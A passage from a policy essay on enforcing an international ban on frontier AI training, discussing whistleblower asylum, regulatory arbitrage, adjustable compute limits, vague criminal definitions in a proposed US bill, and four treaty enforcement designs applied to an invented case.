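The other weak point is people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. They suggest that states offer asylum and money to researchers who report forbidden work. An engineer at a laboratory sheltered by her own government can't rely on that government to protect her if she reports the work, so asylum could be worth more to her than any domestic law. The offer might also make the laboratory's managers unsure whom they could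 trust.

### Moving to the most lenient country

A company might avoid heavy penalties by moving its training run to a country with light ones. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) warn of a "race to the bottom", in which governments relax their rules to give their own companies an advantage. A small country could benefit from hosting these training runs, since it would collect the taxes and electricity fees while most of the danger fell on everyone else.

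Moving the largest projects takes years because they need huge power supplies and buildings. A training run just above 10²⁴ FLOP needs far less equipment, which a company can rent abroad without moving any employees.

Laws that cover what citizens and companies do abroad can partly prevent companies from moving prohibited research to lenient countries. Scher and colleagues' draft adds a ban on helping with prohibited research in another country, including by funding it or hosting the computers. Their example is a company in one country that employs someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each of the three governments would have to stop the part that happened on its territory. To avoid enforcement, the company would have to find three lenient countries or move everything to one.

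### Limits that have to change

A fixed compute limit becomes weaker as programmers find better methods. According to research that Scher and colleagues cite, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a run of about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP could produce a model that needs 10²⁴ today. A single advance can also cause a sudden drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may have cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

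A regulator might therefore have to lower the compute limit every year, and sometimes within weeks, but the legality principle requires that people be warned before they can be punished. American drug law is a workable model. Since 1984 the Attorney General has been able to ban a new drug temporarily after 30 days' public notice, without waiting for Congress. The Supreme Court upheld this power in *Touby v. United States* (1991). A regulator could lower a compute limit in the same way, with criminal penalties for runs that begin after the notice period.

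Thirty days is too long if a laboratory is already using a dangerous new method. For that case, national law can make it a crime to knowingly disobey a regulator's order to stop. The offence would already exist when the order arrived. Use of the method before the order would go unpunished, which seems an acceptable trade-off for stopping it at once.

### Definitions a jury could apply

A criminal ban on superintelligence itself is harder to define than a compute limit, which is a number. The ban needs words that a jury can apply, and critics doubt that the Sanders and Casar bill has them. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, objects to its ban on systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate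 AI research. The ban applies to any system with even one of these characteristics, including a system used only inside a company.

Schlangen points out that the bill's sponsors have said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By their own description, the bill would therefore ban models that leading laboratories are developing now. He also criticises the bill for punishing recklessness as well as intent, and for not defining the term "recursive self-improvement". Casar wants the new Congress to prioritise a narrower bill on recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI.

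The bill is broad because it covers today's models. Its sponsors could reply that they mean to stop these systems, and voters can decide whether they agree. The bill's vague wording is a more serious legal problem. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. A jury would have to decide whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, and an engineer would have to guess the jury's decision beforehand.

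American courts sometimes strike down criminal laws that require this kind of guess. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that imposed longer sentences on people with earlier convictions for crimes posing a "serious potential risk" of injury. The justices found that judges could not apply this test predictably. Judging what "could lead to" superintelligence looks at least as uncertain, since nobody has built one. The six characteristics listed in the definition help, but it seems to leave room for others.

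It is probably best to keep the vague questions out of the criminal trial. A regulator with technical staff could decide whether a system's abilities are dangerous and order the company to stop, and a jury would decide only whether the company disobeyed the order or exceeded a numerical limit. Even a numerical limit needs careful drafting. Scher and colleagues count operations in two ways and use the higher total, so that a company can't lower its total by changing the format of its numbers. Trager and colleagues note that a company might also split a run between several data centres to stay below the size that regulators check.

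### One training run under four designs

In a hypothetical country with cheap electricity, the maximum fine for illegal AI training is $200,000. A company there trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the treaty limit, and expects to earn $5 billion from it. The clauses below are invented.

| Design | Clause |
|---|---|
| Pure delegation | "Each state party shall punish training above 10²⁴ FLOP." |
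| Penalty floor and peer review | "The maximum fine shall be at least $10 billion. Other parties shall review each state's enforcement every year." |
| Amendable annex | "The annex sets the limit and the penalties. Two-thirds of the parties may amend it." |
| Conditional access | "States parties shall trade AI chips and AI products only with states that have certified enforcement." |

Under pure delegation, where national law sets the penalty, the country fines the company $200,000 and reports that it has punished the offence, and the company keeps the model. Delegation works only if governments want the ban to work, and it fails here because the country would rather keep the company than punish it.

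With a penalty floor, the country must allow fines of up to $10 billion, which would outweigh the company's gain if punishment were likely enough. But the floor applies only to the maximum fine, so a judge could impose $200,000 again, and prosecutors may never bring the case. The reviewers might arrive eight months later and publish a damning report. That could persuade a government that cares about its reputation to prosecute the next company, though many governments in the OECD's bribery system have put up with criticism for years. This design needs reviewers who can see prosecutors' files and talk to the company's staff. It fails if the government is willing to accept the criticism in order to host the industry.

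An annex would let the parties lower the limit or raise the penalties without renegotiating the treaty. Similarly, under ship safety rules, an adopted technical amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough governments object. But a government that objects in time is not bound, and a lenient country would have good reason to object. National laws would also have to refer to the annex as amended, which may be difficult in the United States. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that later decisions by the ozone treaty's parties about a pesticide were not law that American courts could enforce. A tougher annex would also come too late to punish the finished run. An annex would be most useful for keeping the limit up to date in countries that already enforce it.

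Conditional access changes the government's incentives rather than the company's. Suppose the country earns $300 million a year from hosting illegal runs, and would lose $6 billion a year if other countries stopped selling it chips and buying its AI products. The threat should work if the government thinks there is more than a 5% chance that they will carry it out. The government would then have its own reason to search the data centre and prosecute the company.

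Trager and colleagues developed this idea in detail, but only for civilian AI. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Certified countries would refuse to import goods that use AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them specialised chips. The standards could require a licence for training above a set limit, for example 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. A poor country acting in good faith could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but would still have to impose the penalties itself.

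Certification would depend on whether a country has passed its rules and can reliably enforce them. The $200,000 fine would probably fail that test. Aviation already works similarly. A UN agency audits each country's safety oversight, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that oversight falls short.

The weakness is that each government may hope others will bear the cost of cutting off trade. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A country that kept selling chips to the offender would then risk losing its own certificate, so governments would have to organise to avoid enforcement rather than to carry it out. The chips condition could also begin with one large exporter. Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in the Senate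 in March, would restrict American exports of advanced chips to countries without laws to protect people from AI's dangers.

Conditional access requires control over the supply of chips, which smugglers will try to evade. After the United States tightened its rules on chip sales to China in 2022, it extended restrictions to other countries where it saw a risk of diversion, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts. Software is even harder to stop at a border than chips. Cutting off access to software can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a company that disabled its models for every user because it could not quickly restrict them by nationality to comply with an American order. The import ban might also face a challenge under world trade rules, which allow some exceptions for health and security.

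In the invented case, the company still has its trained model and the chips it bought before the ban. Losing trade would make its next model harder to build but would not remove this one, so the certified countries would also have to demand its destruction before they restored trade. The threat of losing trade also depends on the largest markets staying in the system. Trager and colleagues warn that if a key state left, others might follow and stop requiring trade restrictions, if the system survived at all. The country with the $200,000 fine could then buy chips again.
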